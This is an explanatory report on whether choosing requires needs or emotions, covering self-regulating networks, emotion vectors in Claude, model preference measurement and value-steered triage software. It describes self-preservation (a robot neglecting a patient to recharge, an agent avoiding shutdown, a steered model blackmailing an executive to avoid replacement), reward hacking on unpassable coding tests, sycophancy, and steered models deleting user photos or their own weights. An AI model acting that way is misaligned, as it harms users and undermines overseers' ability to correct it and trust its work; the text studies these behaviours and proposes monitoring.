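In 2019 Man and Damasio proposed that machines which regulate their own condition could have something like feelings, and that this might help them adapt to a changing world. They thought information becomes meaningful to a system when it bears on the system's survival. In *Need is All You Need* (2022), Man, Damasio and Neven tested part of this idea with a neural network that classifies handwritten digits.

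The network can change its learning rate, which is how much it adjusts after each image, by "ingesting" a digit it is shown. Digits from 0 to 4 lower the rate and digits from 5 to 9 raise it. At regular intervals, for example every 100 images, the network either ingests the current digit or rejects it. To decide, it tests a copy of itself on recent images at both the current and the changed rate, and ingests the digit only if the changed rate gives better accuracy.

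The researchers then made the task unstable by repeatedly swapping the labels of two digits, so that every 0 became a "nine" and every 9 a "zero". Without swaps, a network with a fixed learning rate did best. The self-regulating one was only slightly less accurate up to about 10 swaps per pass through the data. At 500 swaps, or one every 100 images, the fixed network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating network kept improving. A network whose learning rate drifted randomly performed erratically. The results were similar with pictures of clothing.

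When the rate of swapping varied, the self-regulating network raised its learning rate during unstable periods but was slow to lower it afterwards, which may have reduced its accuracy in stable periods.

The experiment shows that adjusting the learning rate helps when the labels keep changing, but not that the network needed something at stake. In the published pseudocode, the rate changes by the effect the network predicted for the digit, even if it misread the digit. A misreading therefore affects which change the network tries, but the network keeps the change only if it improves accuracy on recent images. An ordinary program could test a higher and a lower rate each time, without ingesting digits, and might do just as well. The researchers didn't include that comparison, and they acknowledge that they didn't test their method against standard ways of adjusting learning rates, such as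 the Adam optimiser.

Man and colleagues distinguish their network from ordinary reinforcement learning because it protects its own ability to make good decisions instead of maximising an arbitrary reward. Making good decisions in turn helps it protect that ability. They criticise earlier "homeostatic" systems for regulating numbers that had no necessary effect on how the systems worked. They praise Keramati and Gutkin's work on simulated agents, but the same criticism seems to apply to it, because the program runs equally well whatever an agent's "temperature" is.

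AlphaZero is the best counterexample to the view that good judgement requires a stake in the outcome. It learns to tell good positions from bad ones even though losing a game does it no harm. A defender of that view could call its value function a kind of emotion, as with the insulin controller's score. Li and colleagues report that the AI researcher Yann LeCun holds a similar view of emotion, in which emotions correspond to built-in costs and a trained "critic" that predicts outcomes. But their survey also cites AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, as a system that succeeds without emotion, although it too estimates the value of positions.

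A stake could still supply the reward, which a value function can't do alone. AlphaZero learns what helps it win because people set winning as its reward. A robot sent to a distant planet might meet conditions that nobody had planned for, and the need to keep its batteries charged and its joints warm would give it a reason to prefer some actions to others. But a machine could use such a need to rank options only by their effect on itself, so the need wouldn't help a medical system decide whether a man should risk incontinence to reduce the chance that his cancer spreads.

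### When an agent's needs conflict with its users' interests

A machine with needs may also put them ahead of people's. A hospital robot's battery might be 6 units below its set point while a patient's unmet request counts as a shortage of 2. Under the squared formula, charging by 2 units scores 20 and meeting the request scores 4, so the robot charges and leaves the patient waiting. In the version with fourth powers, meeting the request would score 4 for a fully charged robot but only about 0.2 for this one. It makes sense for a starving animal to lose interest in almost everything except food, but a nurse would regard the same behaviour in a robot as a dangerous fault.

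Man and colleagues acknowledge the problem of self-preserving robots. They cite the 2019 proposal's remedy, which is to give machines more feelings so that they can understand other creatures' interests and have empathy. But the hospital robot already registers the patient's need, and adding empathy wouldn't determine how much that need should count. If its designers multiplied the patient's part of the squared formula by 10, meeting the request would earn 40 and the robot would stay. It would still leave once its battery was more than 11 units short. Leaving then might be right, since a robot with a dead battery can't help anyone, but the designers would have to choose the point at which it leaves.

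Agents without needs can also have reasons to protect themselves. Li and colleagues say the cautious robot saves energy because running out would stop it from finishing its task. If a person cancels the task, the robot no longer has that reason. Man and colleagues say of their network that "the object of the game is simply to keep playing the game". A capable agent with that aim would have a reason to avoid being switched off even when it had no work to do.

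Li and colleagues recommend limiting the strength of artificial emotions and adding a control that can suspend the emotional component if it conflicts with safety rules. They also rate this kind of control as absent. It would be easier to build if the agent had no need of its own to stay on. Designers could leave continued operation out of what the agent regulates, and let a low battery matter only when it threatens a task that someone still wants done.

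## Emotion representations and preferences in language models

Programmers wrote drives into Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents, but a language model may develop something that works like emotions through training, without anyone writing it in. A model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of human writing, and it can predict a frustrated customer's next sentence better if it represents frustration in some way. Its developers then train it to reply as a helpful assistant. They can't plan for every situation the assistant will face, so the model may fill the gaps with what it has learned about how people react.

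In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for emotion representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and tested whether they affect its choices. The researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They don't claim that the model feels anything.

### Finding the emotion vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents each token in its context as a long list of numbers. An emotion vector is a direction in the space of these lists that corresponds to an emotion concept, such as "calm" or "desperate".

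The researchers started with 171 emotion words. For each word, Claude wrote short stories about a character feeling that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to put up a fence. This produced about 205,000 stories. The researchers told Claude not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey the emotion through the character's actions, thoughts and circumstances.

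The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activity in each story from the 50th token onwards. From these averages they calculated

vector for an emotion = average over that emotion's stories − average across all the emotions

If the activity consisted of only two numbers, and "desperate" stories averaged (5, 2) while the average across emotions was (3, 1), the "desperate" vector would be (2, 1). Some of that difference could come from features of the text unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers recorded the model's activity on unemotional text, found the main directions in which the activity varied, and removed them from every vector.

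Several checks suggested that the vectors represent the emotions they are named after. In a large collection of other documents, each vector was most active on passages about its emotion. The "desperate" vector makes the model more likely to produce words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt". The main dimension along which the vectors differ correlates with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is (r = 0.81), and the second correlates with their ratings of how intense it is (r = 0.66).

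The most convincing check varied only the dose in a user's message about taking Tylenol. The user cheerfully says their pain is gone and asks for help getting more. When the dose changed from 1,000 to a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the model's later layers. The user expressed no fear in either version, so the vector seems to track how dangerous the situation is and not just the tone of the message.

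### Emotions or word associations?

A ban on emotion words doesn't remove the words that usually appear near them. In one of the "desperate" stories, for example, a man has lost his job and his wife, and faces arrest. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested how much such vocabulary reveals, using an older technique that gives each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to appear with. The test averaged these numbers over a story, ignoring word order.

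Anthropic hadn't released its stories, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions that another model had written from the same instructions. Classifying by the averages gave the right emotion for 41% to 51% of the stories on new topics, compared with about 8% for guessing. Reading an emotion from a model's internal activity therefore doesn't prove that the model represents anything beyond word associations. Sofroniew and colleagues had themselves expected that a simple technique might find a similar arrangement of emotions.

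Keeman (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Whether, Not Which*, using 96 short scenes without emotion words. One describes a kitchen table set for two, with one plate untouched and a small urn opposite. A simple classifier that read the activity of six small open models separated the emotional scenes from neutral ones perfectly. When telling eight emotions apart, it scored only 1% to 7% lower than on passages with emotion words. Keeman concludes that the models don't just spot keywords. The experiment rules out reliance on words such as "devastated", but "urn" is also a strong clue, and Barenholtz's results show how informative such clues can be.

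The objection about word averages doesn't apply to the Tylenol example, because the wording hardly changes. It also doesn't apply to steering, in which researchers add a vector to a model's internal activity to see how its behaviour changes.

### The preference experiment

To find out what Claude prefers, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 64 activities in eight categories, including helpful, social, neutral, aversive and unsafe ones. They presented two activities at a time, labelled A and B, and recorded which letter the model rated as the more likely answer. The 64 activities form 2,016 pairs, and presenting each pair in both orders makes 4,032 questions. If each pair appeared in only one order, a model that always answered "A" would seem to prefer some activities to others.

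The researchers converted the answers into Elo scores, the rating system for chess players. On the usual Elo scale, the chance of choosing one activity over another is

P(first over second) = 1 / (1 + 10^((second score − first score) / 400))

The model is equally likely to choose either of two options with equal scores, and it chooses an option with a 400-point lead about ten times as often as the other. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, "format data into tables and spreadsheets" scored 1,374, and "help someone defraud elderly people of their savings" scored 583. Given the gap between the first two, the model would almost never choose formatting data over being trusted.

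The researchers next asked the model how it would feel about each activity on its own, and measured how active each emotion vector was on the words describing it. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to have high scores (correlation 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to have low scores (correlation −0.74). Either vector alone accounts for about half of the variation in the scores.

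A correlation could arise without the vectors affecting the choice, so the researchers also used steering. They divided the activities into two equal groups, added an emotion vector to the model's activations while it processed the descriptions in one group, and asked about all the pairs again. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. If two activities had equal scores before steering, the chance of choosing the steered one would change from 50% to about 77% with "blissful" or 15% with "hostile". The researchers repeated this with 35 vectors. The more closely a vector had tracked the model's preferences before steering, the more it shifted them, with a correlation of 0.85.

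These vectors fit the definition of emotion-like evaluation, since they mark options as good or bad and changing them changes which option the model picks. But the model only chose between descriptions of activities and did not carry any out, so the experiment can't show whether it would work harder at a preferred task or try to avoid a disliked one. For example, a model that ranks formatting spreadsheets low may still do it well when asked.

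It is also unclear what the steering changed. The researchers added the vector, nominally half the typical size of the model's own activity, to the words of the description. This could have made spreadsheet formatting register as more pleasant without changing how strongly the model favours pleasant activities. Similarly, a person might pick a dish because a waiter described it more appealingly, even if their tastes haven't changed.

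The researchers also put the same questions to the model before it was trained as an assistant. Its preferences were very similar, differing mainly on harmful tasks, which the trained assistant consistently ranked lower. This suggests that most of the ranking comes from human writing and that the developer adjusted part of it. Nobody at Anthropic chose the score of 1,374 for spreadsheets, whereas an insulin controller's designer can look up the weight it gives to low blood sugar.

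### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

Other tests required the model to do more than choose a letter. In one, it plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from emails that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail him. The researchers used an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version readily recognised the scenario as a test and so did not blackmail anyone. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that the released model rarely resorts to blackmail.

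Another experiment gave the model programming tasks that no honest solution could pass. For example, the model had to add up 100,000 numbers in a ten-thousandth of a second, about five times faster than the standard method allowed. It could cheat because the numbers in the test lists rose in equal steps, so a formula gave the total immediately. One solution checked only the first ten numbers for this pattern, so it would have given wrong totals, without any warning, for lists that broke the pattern later. Researchers call this reward hacking because the program passes the tests without doing what the task was for.

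Steering with the "desperate" or "calm" vector had large effects on both tests. The added vector was 5% of the typical size of the model's activity.

| | No steering | Towards "desperate" | Away from "calm" | Away from "desperate" | Towards "calm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in one scenario | 22% | 72% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Cheating on the addition task | 30% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Across seven programming tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it. The rate fell from about 65% with steering away from "calm" to about 10% with steering towards it.

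Other accounts of the study describe the blackmail result slightly differently. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, attribute the rise from 22% to 72% to raising "desperate" while suppressing "calm". The original paper reports these as separate interventions, with raising "desperate" alone producing the 72%. Changing either vector alone could also reduce the rate to zero. Anthropic's summary gives 22% as the rate across a set of scenarios, but the paper reports it for a single scenario.

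Negative emotions differed in their effect on blackmail. Steering towards "sad" reduced it, as did steering towards "happy". Steering slightly towards "angry" increased it, but steering strongly made the model expose the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Steering away from "nervous" also increased blackmail, and the model's written reasoning then showed fewer moral reservations. In people, too, anxiety can prevent bad decisions as well as good ones.

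A supervisor who read only the model's text would not always have noticed the steering. When steered away from "calm", the model wrote in capitals and discussed whether to cheat. When it was steered toward "desperate", it cheated on the addition task just as often, but its reasoning looked composed. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest monitoring the vectors while a model is in use and having a person review its output when "desperate" or "angry" becomes unusually active. They also warn that training a model not to express negative emotions might only teach it to conceal them.

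Steering towards "calm" did not improve the model's behaviour in every test. It increased sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as did steering towards "happy" or "loving". Steering away from these emotions made the model needlessly harsh. In one example, a user believes that their paintings predict the future and is scared to paint disasters. Without steering, the model politely suggested testing the belief by sealing a dated painting in front of a witness. Steered towards "loving", it called the paintings a profound gift. Steered away from "calm", it swore at the user and told them to see a psychiatrist immediately.

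A developer who increased "calm" to prevent cheating might therefore get a model that agrees too readily with a patient who has misread their symptoms. Deciding how much flattery to accept in return for less cheating is another choice of value weights, but adjusting a vector is a much cruder way to set those weights than changing a number in a cost function.

These results show that emotion vectors can change a model's choices, but not that the model needs them to choose. Testing that would require removing all the emotion representations and checking whether the model could still choose sensibly between options. Steering away from "desperate" made the model behave better, but it pushes the activity in the opposite direction instead of removing the representation, and it leaves the other emotions in place.

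### Do the vectors amount to emotions?

Sofroniew and colleagues call what they found "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour that resemble those of a person with the emotion and depend on these internal representations. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think this definition requires too little. They argue that emotions have two functions. One is to interpret a situation according to its context, and they accept that Claude does some of this. The other is to reorganise how the mind works. Fear, for instance, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares a person to flee, and these changes last until the danger has passed.

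Goldenberg and Gross find no such reorganisation in Claude. The model runs the same fixed sequence of calculations for every token, and they argue that an emotion vector affects the output in the same way as any other feature of the context. They would accept evidence of sustained changes in attention, processing speed and the kinds of response a model gives, without requiring a body or conscious feeling. They point out that a frightened crowd can show such changes without sharing one brain.

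A language model runs a fixed sequence of calculations, but how much it draws on each earlier word depends on its internal activity, so adding a vector could change what it attends to. A model can also, in a sense, decide faster or slower by writing less or more reasoning first. The steering experiments measured choices and text, so whether the "desperate" vector narrows a model's attention remains an open question, though researchers could test it.

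Goldenberg and Gross also object that each of Claude's emotions has one consistent signature, whereas brain imaging finds that the same human emotion varies between people and occasions. This objection is weaker, because the consistency comes partly from the method. Averaging 1,200 stories produces a single vector for each word, however much the activity varied between stories.

The critics and the researchers largely agree that these states don't last the way human emotions can. A person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but Claude's vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the words it is processing or about to produce. If Claude writes a story, they track the character's emotions. The model also uses much the same vectors for itself, the user and fictional people.

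Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting emotional state by training a classifier on dialogues in which speakers hid their emotions or talked about something else. It picked the right emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents it responded most to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. The researchers don't rule out a lasting state that their methods missed. They also note that a language model may not need one, because it can draw on earlier text whenever an emotion becomes relevant again.

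*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) takes a position close to the critics' and says the evidence concerns emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions. Claude's vectors also differ from Damasio's somatic markers because a person learns the markers from the outcomes of their own choices, while the vectors seem to come mainly from what people have written.

The claim that choosing requires emotion is in difficulty whether or not the vectors are emotions. If they aren't, Claude ranks activities and picks between them without emotion. If they are, the claim requires only a signal that influences the choice, felt or not. Counting the insulin controller's score as emotion-like weakened the claim in the same way.

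### Emotion and choice in other models

Other researchers have studied emotion in language models through the models' choices and self-reports. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, used a game in which one player divides 30 points with another. An observer with 10 points can then pay between 0 and 9 of them to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. Observers gain nothing by punishing, but people often do it, partly out of anger. The researchers compared 1,159 adults with 4,068 simulated participants, created by giving personas to four models: GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Both groups rated how pleasant and how intense their emotions were.

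The models punished more often than people. People punished more when the split was less fair, and they punished less when punishing was more expensive. The models' punishment jumped between a split of 15–15 and one of 16–14 and stayed high from there, as if they were following a rule. In a statistical analysis of what predicted each decision, cost accounted for 31% of the prediction for people and between 11% and 28% for the models. The pleasantness rating accounted for 21% for people, 43% for o3-mini and 41% for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-3.5 punished more when it cost more, which is hard to defend under any ranking of preferences.

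When the researchers left out the emotion ratings, both people and models punished less. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that emotion guides the models' decisions. But a model that has just described an unfair split as very unpleasant may punish it because such a passage usually continues that way. The steering results for the addition task are a reason for caution, since they show that an emotion vector can change a model's choice without the emotion appearing in its text. The points are also worth nothing to a model, so its low sensitivity to cost may not carry over to decisions with real consequences.

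A user's emotions seem to matter less, at least for factual questions. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, added a sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise to questions from six standard tests, then gave the questions to three open models. Accuracy usually changed very little. Medical exam questions were among the least affected, and changing "I am afraid" to "I am extremely afraid" made only a modest further difference. Effects varied more on questions about social situations. No single emotion reliably improved accuracy, but a program trained to pick an emotional sentence for each question produced more consistent gains.

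This is compatible with the large effects of steering. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude represents the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's in nearly unrelated directions, so a frightened user won't necessarily push the model towards fear. In one conversation, the "calm" vector was inactive during a user's frantic message but active during the reply. Exam questions also have right answers, so answering them depends little on how the model ranks values. A frightened patient's question about whether to have surgery is a different test, because the fear may be a reason to weigh the options differently.

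Steering has changed behaviour in other models too. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) adjusted the pleasantness, intensity and sense of control of emotional states inside Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They report that some states improved its reasoning and safety, but that more of an emotion wasn't always better. In multi-step tasks, the effects accumulated from one decision to the next. Barenholtz describes a 2026 study by Tagliabue and colleagues that found a direction for pain in 25 open models. When the researchers steered models with it, some chose actions that deleted a user's photos or the model's own weights, the numbers that make it work.

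### Do models have stable preferences?

An Elo score does not prove that a model has a stable preference. Suppose a model always picks writing over coding, coding over translation and translation over writing. Each activity wins half its comparisons, so all three get the same score, as they would if the model had no preference and answered at random. Elo gives every activity a score even when no ranking fits the choices. Models therefore need a separate test for such circles, as did the brain-injured patients who chose between chocolate bars.

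*Utility Engineering* (2025) applies this kind of test to language models. It collects a model's choices across many scenarios and checks whether a single consistent utility function could explain them. It also checks whether the model values gambles at their expected utility. For example, suppose a model's choices between guaranteed outcomes imply utilities of 10, 4 and 0 for three of them. An even chance of the best or the worst is then worth 5, so the model should prefer that gamble to the middle outcome, but not if the middle outcome were worth 6.

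The paper reports that models' preferences become more coherent as the models become more capable, and argues that these preferences amount to value systems that developers didn't explicitly program. It proposes research on controlling these preferences as well as measuring them, because correcting a model's outward behaviour may not be enough once it acts more autonomously. The preference experiment on Claude fits the idea that much of a model's preference ranking can form before a developer starts to shape it.

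A coherent ranking of preferences can still be a bad one. A model that always put the hospital's costs ahead of the patient's survival would pass every test for circular preferences. A ranking can also be coherent under one prompt and different under another. GPT-4 gave opposite answers about growth hormone in the roles of a children's specialist and an insurer's representative, and each answer could have come from a consistent utility function.

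Smaller changes can matter too. In the punishment game, Liu and colleagues kept the split and the cost the same and found that models were more likely to punish when first asked for an emotion rating. A researcher measuring the models' preference for fairness would therefore get different results with and without the rating.

People's answers also shift with the wording, but a patient can notice that two answers conflict and think about which one they meant. The patient will also live with the result. A model's answer may depend on an instruction that the patient never sees. A hospital relying on a model's ranking would have to measure the ranking with the exact instructions it planned to use, and again whenever it changed the instructions or the model.

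## Triage software that follows a chosen person's priorities

A language model picks up preferences in training, but a developer could steer it to follow a particular person's priorities instead. DARPA, the US military's research agency, is testing this idea in a programme called In the Moment. The programme began with battlefield triage, in which a medic with too little help and too few supplies decides which casualties to treat first. According to DARPA (2024), the programme aims to develop algorithms that people trust to make decisions independently in difficult domains.

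A domain counts as difficult if trusted experts disagree and no right answer exists, as Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, explain. Researchers therefore can't mark the software against an answer key, so they compare it with a person:

1. They write scenarios on which experts disagree. For example, a medic can treat several moderately wounded soldiers or one who is close to death.
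2. They put the scenarios to trusted people and use the answers to measure attributes, such as how strongly someone favours saving the most lives.
3. They turn one person's measurements into a target profile.
4. They steer the software towards that profile, give it similar scenarios and score how closely its choices match the person's.

The original plan, which DARPA (2022) describes, also set up a separate team to deal with law, ethics and military policy.

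### From answers to a profile

*Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes how one of the programme's teams builds the profiles. The team records a person's answers as a distribution instead of an average. Suppose a medic answers ten questions on a scale from 0 (always treats the worst injured) to 1 (always saves the most people), with eight answers at 0.8 and two at 0.3. The average is 0.7, an answer the medic never gave, while the distribution shows that the medic usually answers 0.8 and sometimes 0.3.

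To compare a person with a system, the team uses a measure called Jensen-Shannon divergence. For distributions P and Q with midpoint M = (P + Q)/2, it is

JSD = ½ × Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ × Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If a medic favours the larger group in 80% of cases, a system that does so in 70% has a divergence of about 0.01, and one that does so in 20% has a divergence of about 0.28.

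The quality of a profile depends on the answers used to build it. Cohn and colleagues estimated that they needed 30 to 50 questions per person for each scenario, but they used about 12 per attribute in one study and six in the next. They filled the gaps with a statistical smoothing method, which can't recover an exception that the questions didn't bring out.

### Steering a language model

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could follow such targets. Cognitive scientists wrote 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and "moral desert". Moral desert is the tendency to favour patients who behaved well, such as someone hurt while helping others. Each scenario offered choices that expressed a high or low level of an attribute. The researchers described the attribute to the model and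 told it which level to aim for.

They also used a form of voting. The model answered five times with the instruction for the target level and five times with the instruction for the opposite level. Each answer in the first set counted as a vote for the option chosen, and each answer in the second set counted as a vote against it. If option A got three votes for and one against, and option B got two for and four against, A would win with a score of 2 to B's −2.

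| Model | Target level | No steering | Instruction only | Instruction and voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | High | 49.4% | 79.6% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | Low | 50.6% | 76.1% | 86.4% |
| Falcon 7B | High | 60.6% | 58.3% | 46.5% |
| Falcon 7B | Low | 39.4% | 38.6% | 48.9% |

A model whose answers don't depend on the target level averages 50% over the two levels, because every answer that matches one misses the other. After steering, Llama 2 scored well above 50%, but Falcon didn't.

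Even the good result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scenarios mostly tested one attribute at a time and their writers meant the link between each choice and its attribute to be obvious. Llama 2 had to identify the fair option, but it rarely had to weigh fairness against saving a life.

A later design handles several attributes together. Kitware, the company that built the software, describes it in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*. The language model now only scores how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and a formula picks the option closest to the target. Suppose the target is 0.8 for saving the most lives and 0.2 for rewarding merit. Treating three moderately wounded soldiers might score (0.9, 0.3), which is 0.14 from the target. Treating one badly wounded soldier who was hurt rescuing others might score (0.3, 0.9), which is 0.86 away, so the software picks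 the three. This design separates the model's assessment of the situation from the person's priorities, so people can inspect each one. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), a paper on the method, adapts existing datasets to test whether a system can follow different combinations of values.

### Stating the weight as a number

Newer models can also follow a value weight stated in an ordinary instruction. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, studied whether models send patients to an emergency department. The weight was how bad it is to miss an emergency relative to making an unnecessary visit. By the treatment threshold formula, a ratio of 10 means referring any patient whose chance of an emergency is above 1/11, or about 9%. A ratio of 0.1 means referring only patients whose chance is above about 91%.

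The researchers first worked out which ratio each model applied when nobody specified one. They asked the model for the probability of an emergency in one query and for a recommendation on what to do in another, then found the ratio that best fitted its choices. As in Basu's pilot, the default ratios varied between models. They also changed with how much reasoning a model did.

An earlier study found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer service, caught only 48% of clear emergencies and sent about 10% of other patients to hospital unnecessarily. Yamin and colleagues couldn't test the same version, so they tested GPT-5-mini, the model it reportedly used. GPT-5-mini ranked cases well by how likely they were to be emergencies. Instructing it to treat a missed emergency as five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit increased the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 50%, without increasing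 unnecessary referrals.

That result is better than a change of weights alone should produce, because a lower threshold normally also leads to more unnecessary referrals. Yamin and colleagues suggest that the deployed service may not have followed any single consistent ratio. If so, stating one would have made its choices more coherent as well as more cautious.

Models differed in how closely they followed the instruction. GPT-5.4 stayed close to the requested ratio even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini without reasoning hardly changed. Claude Fable 5 moved toward the requested ratio, but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios.

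### Do people delegate to software that resembles them?

The In the Moment programme judges its software partly by whether people would hand decisions to it. In the first full test by Cohn and colleagues, 32 military medics, emergency doctors, nurses and paramedics rated decision-makers without knowing whether each was human. How closely a decision-maker's priorities matched a participant's did not predict trust, whether the priority was saving the most lives or favouring patients likely to recover good function.

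The team then made the scenarios clearer and added a severity score for each injury. In the next study, similarity predicted trust and delegation for saving lives but not for quality of life. It predicted them for both attributes only after the researchers re-scored the same data with a method they had developed in response to the weak result. That method still needs to be tested on new participants.

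The strongest result comes from McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, who analysed responses from 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. They measured four attributes:

- favouring patients who were less to blame for the situation
- favouring patients from one's own unit
- protecting one's own safety
- searching for more casualties instead of staying with current ones

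Steered software matched its targets significantly better than unsteered software on all four and on combined profiles taken from real participants. When participants had to delegate to one or the other, they chose the steered version 85% of the time. According to Kitware, the programme's second phase aimed to raise this preference from 60% to 85%.

Similarity was much more weakly related to trust. Its correlation with trust ratings was 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for combinations, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation in trust. The two results are compatible because a small difference can settle a forced choice between two systems. But a medic who prefers one system might still not want either of them to treat casualties alone.

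People without medical training showed a similar pattern. Smith and colleagues had 263 civilians rate their trust in simulated decision-makers that made either the same choice as they did or the opposite one. Agreement multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87. Explanations made no statistically significant difference. Smith and colleagues suggest that explanations helped most when people already agreed with the decision, but their statistical test doesn't support this.

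These studies measure trust, not the quality of decisions. A medic who favours his own unit may trust software because it shares that bias. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that sensible delegation depends not only on an agent's values but also on how accurate its beliefs are and which actions it can take. Trusting an agent with every possible problem would require near-perfect agreement on values and complete confidence in its beliefs, and matching a medic on four attributes provides far less than that.

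### Learning weights from behaviour

Written questions may not reveal how a person acts under pressure. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose learning a person's values from what they do. Their method estimates how far each action serves each value, and then how much each value counts. It assumes that the person ranks actions by a weighted sum:

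total = w₁ × (score on value 1) + w₂ × (score on value 2) + …

The researchers tested the method in two simulations, one of firefighting and one of choosing routes on a road network modelled on Shanghai's. The method has to learn what each value means in practice as well as its weight, whereas the triage studies began with attributes that researchers had defined.

The difficulty is that different weights can produce the same choices. Suppose a medic's options have scores for the number of survivors and for how well they will recover, and w is the weight on survivors, with 1 − w on recovery. The medic makes two choices:

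- She picks (6, 2) over (3, 4). This requires 6w + 2(1 − w) to be more than 3w + 4(1 − w), so w must be above 0.4.
- She picks (2, 7) over (5, 1). This requires w to be below about 0.67.

Any weight between 0.4 and 0.67 fits both choices. If she next has to choose between (5, 3) and (3, 5), a weight of 0.6 favours the first and a weight of 0.45 favours the second. Two programs that had learned these different weights would both have matched her choices so far, but they would now treat different patients.

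Observing more choices helps only if they involve a trade-off. If the medic picks (6, 4) over (3, 2), she reveals nothing about w, because the first option is better on both values. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues report that correlations between values complicated learning in the road simulation for this reason. For example, if the fastest road is usually also the cheapest, a driver who takes it could care about either speed or cost.

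A program that learns a person's priorities may also treat a mistake as a priority. Inverse reinforcement learning, one of the techniques in the paper, usually assumes that the person acts in the best way available. If an exhausted medic overlooks a casualty, the program may infer that she gives that kind of patient low priority.

A few dozen choices are often too few to establish a doctor's priorities. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 25 doctors 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. They estimated how much weight each doctor gave to respecting the patient's wishes, doing good, avoiding harm and being fair. For 14 of the 25, the researchers couldn't rule out equal weights for all four values. Doctors also disagreed about which values were at stake. When they labelled each option as promoting, violating or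 being neutral towards each value, pairs of doctors gave the same label only 59% of the time.

### An option that no weights select

Even if the software knew the right weights, adding up weighted scores might not express what the person wants. Suppose a flood has cut off two villages, and a relief team has one boat of medicine. Taking it all to the northern village would save ten people there and none in the south. Taking it all to the southern village would do the reverse. Visiting both would waste time and save four people in each. With w as the weight on the north, the plans score as follows:

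| Weight on the north (w) | North only (10, 0) | South only (0, 10) | Both (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 2 | 4 |

Visiting both villages always scores 4, because 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4. The better of the other two plans always scores at least 5, since either w or 1 − w must be at least a half. So no choice of weights selects visiting both, even though neither alternative is better for both villages. If visiting both saved six people in each village, it would score highest for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

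Someone who thinks each life counts equally could defend the sum, because visiting both villages saves eight people instead of ten. But a relief worker could reasonably refuse to abandon a whole village, and no value of w would make the software follow her priorities.

Other rules could lead the software to help both villages. It could choose the plan that is best for the worse-off village, which gives the three plans scores of 0, 0 and 4. It could also add up the square roots of the villages' scores, so that the first lives saved in a village count more than later ones. This gives about 3.2 for helping either village alone and 4 for helping both. The designer could also keep the weighted sum and add a separate score for fairness.

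Each rule has drawbacks. A rule that puts the worse-off village first would choose (4, 4) over (30, 3), saving one more person in that village but letting 25 more people die overall. Kitware's closest-to-target rule with a target of (5, 5) would choose the balanced plan, but it would also choose (4, 4) over (8, 8). That may make sense if the scores describe a decision-maker's style, but not if they count lives. Someone still has to choose the rule, which is as much a value judgement as choosing the weights.

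### Hard choices

All these rules give every option a number, so for any two options, either one scores higher or they tie. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that in a hard choice, neither option is better and they aren't equally good either.

The main argument for this relies on a small improvement, and applies to the man with prostate cancer from the start of this report. Suppose he understands the figures and finds neither surgery nor monitoring better. The hospital then offers a slightly better surgery, with one day less in hospital. He prefers this to the original surgery but still doesn't prefer it to monitoring. If the original surgery and monitoring had been exactly equal, he should have preferred the improved surgery to monitoring, so they weren't equal.

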